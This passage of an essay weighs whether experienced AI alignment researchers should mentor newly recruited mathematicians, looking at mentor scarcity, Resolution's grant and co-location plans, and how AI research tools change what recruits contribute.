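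The disagreements weaken the case for working with a single partner more than they weaken the case for getting advice. Because feedback is slow, even a fairly unreliable judge can improve the mathematician's choice of ideas, as the example with a 31% chance showed. But two insiders who disagree, and who each read her work for an afternoon a month, might help her more than one who reads it every day. If both think an idea is bad, she should take that seriously, and if only one does, she at least learns what they disagree about.

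#### Too few mentors

Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, which weakens the case for pairing because their time is valuable elsewhere. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows that money is no longer the main obstacle for some organisations. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Its founders acknowledge that they may make the shortage worse for others. They also don't plan to hire people who need much mentoring.

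A senior recruit may need less help than a student, since she already knows how to run a research project and supervise other people. If she stays in the field, she can also make up for the time an insider spends on her by mentoring others. An insider who gives up 30% of her working time for a year loses 0.3 years of research. If the recruit then spends 10% of her own time on other newcomers for three years, she contributes 0.3 years of mentoring. Murfet now seems to be doing this, since MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* presents him as a mentor. Pairing is therefore a better use of an insider's time when the recruit intends to stay in the field than when she is on a year's leave, though Aaronson trained students in alignment after returning to his university.

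Resolution's founders also think that experts make faster progress when they work in the same building and talk regularly. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. In three years, groups that exchange ideas every six months could do so only six times, whereas two people who met every week could do so about 150 times. This is a good reason to bring Murfet's geometry and Irving's complexity theory together in one building. The founders' view also fits the evidence that distance between universities harms joint projects. But Irving and Murfet both already know alignment well, so they have less to teach each other about the basics than an insider and a newcomer would.

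#### When AI does part of the research

AI models could replace part of what an insider provides, and perhaps even more of what the mathematician provides. Resolution's founders point to rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and to AI models' success in mathematical research, including the disproof of a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. A mathematician who has never trained a neural network can now ask a coding agent to run an experiment, so she needs less practical help from an insider. But an alignment researcher can now ask a model for a proof, and may not need a mathematician.

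This makes some recruits much less valuable than they would have been five years ago. If the mathematician would mainly prove theorems that others had already stated clearly, the funder might do better to buy the insider more computing time. Murfet's contribution would be harder to replace, because he saw that an existing theory could apply to a problem its experts weren't working on. Resolution's founders think the best human researchers are still better than AI models at knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They add that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

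For that kind of work, AI strengthens the case for pairing. The mathematician can judge whether a definition will lead to interesting mathematics, and the insider can judge whether it describes anything that matters for real AI systems. Once they have a good definition, a model can do much of the work that used to take months. But if the model produces a hundred plausible results in a week, someone has to decide which are worth reading, and a newcomer can't do that well by herself.

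Rapid AI progress also leaves a recruit less time to become useful. If the mathematician takes two years to learn the field, and AI systems can do most alignment research by the end of the third, she will have only one year in which her work makes much difference. An insider who shortened her training to six months would raise that to two and a half years. But those six months would also be among the most valuable of the insider's career.
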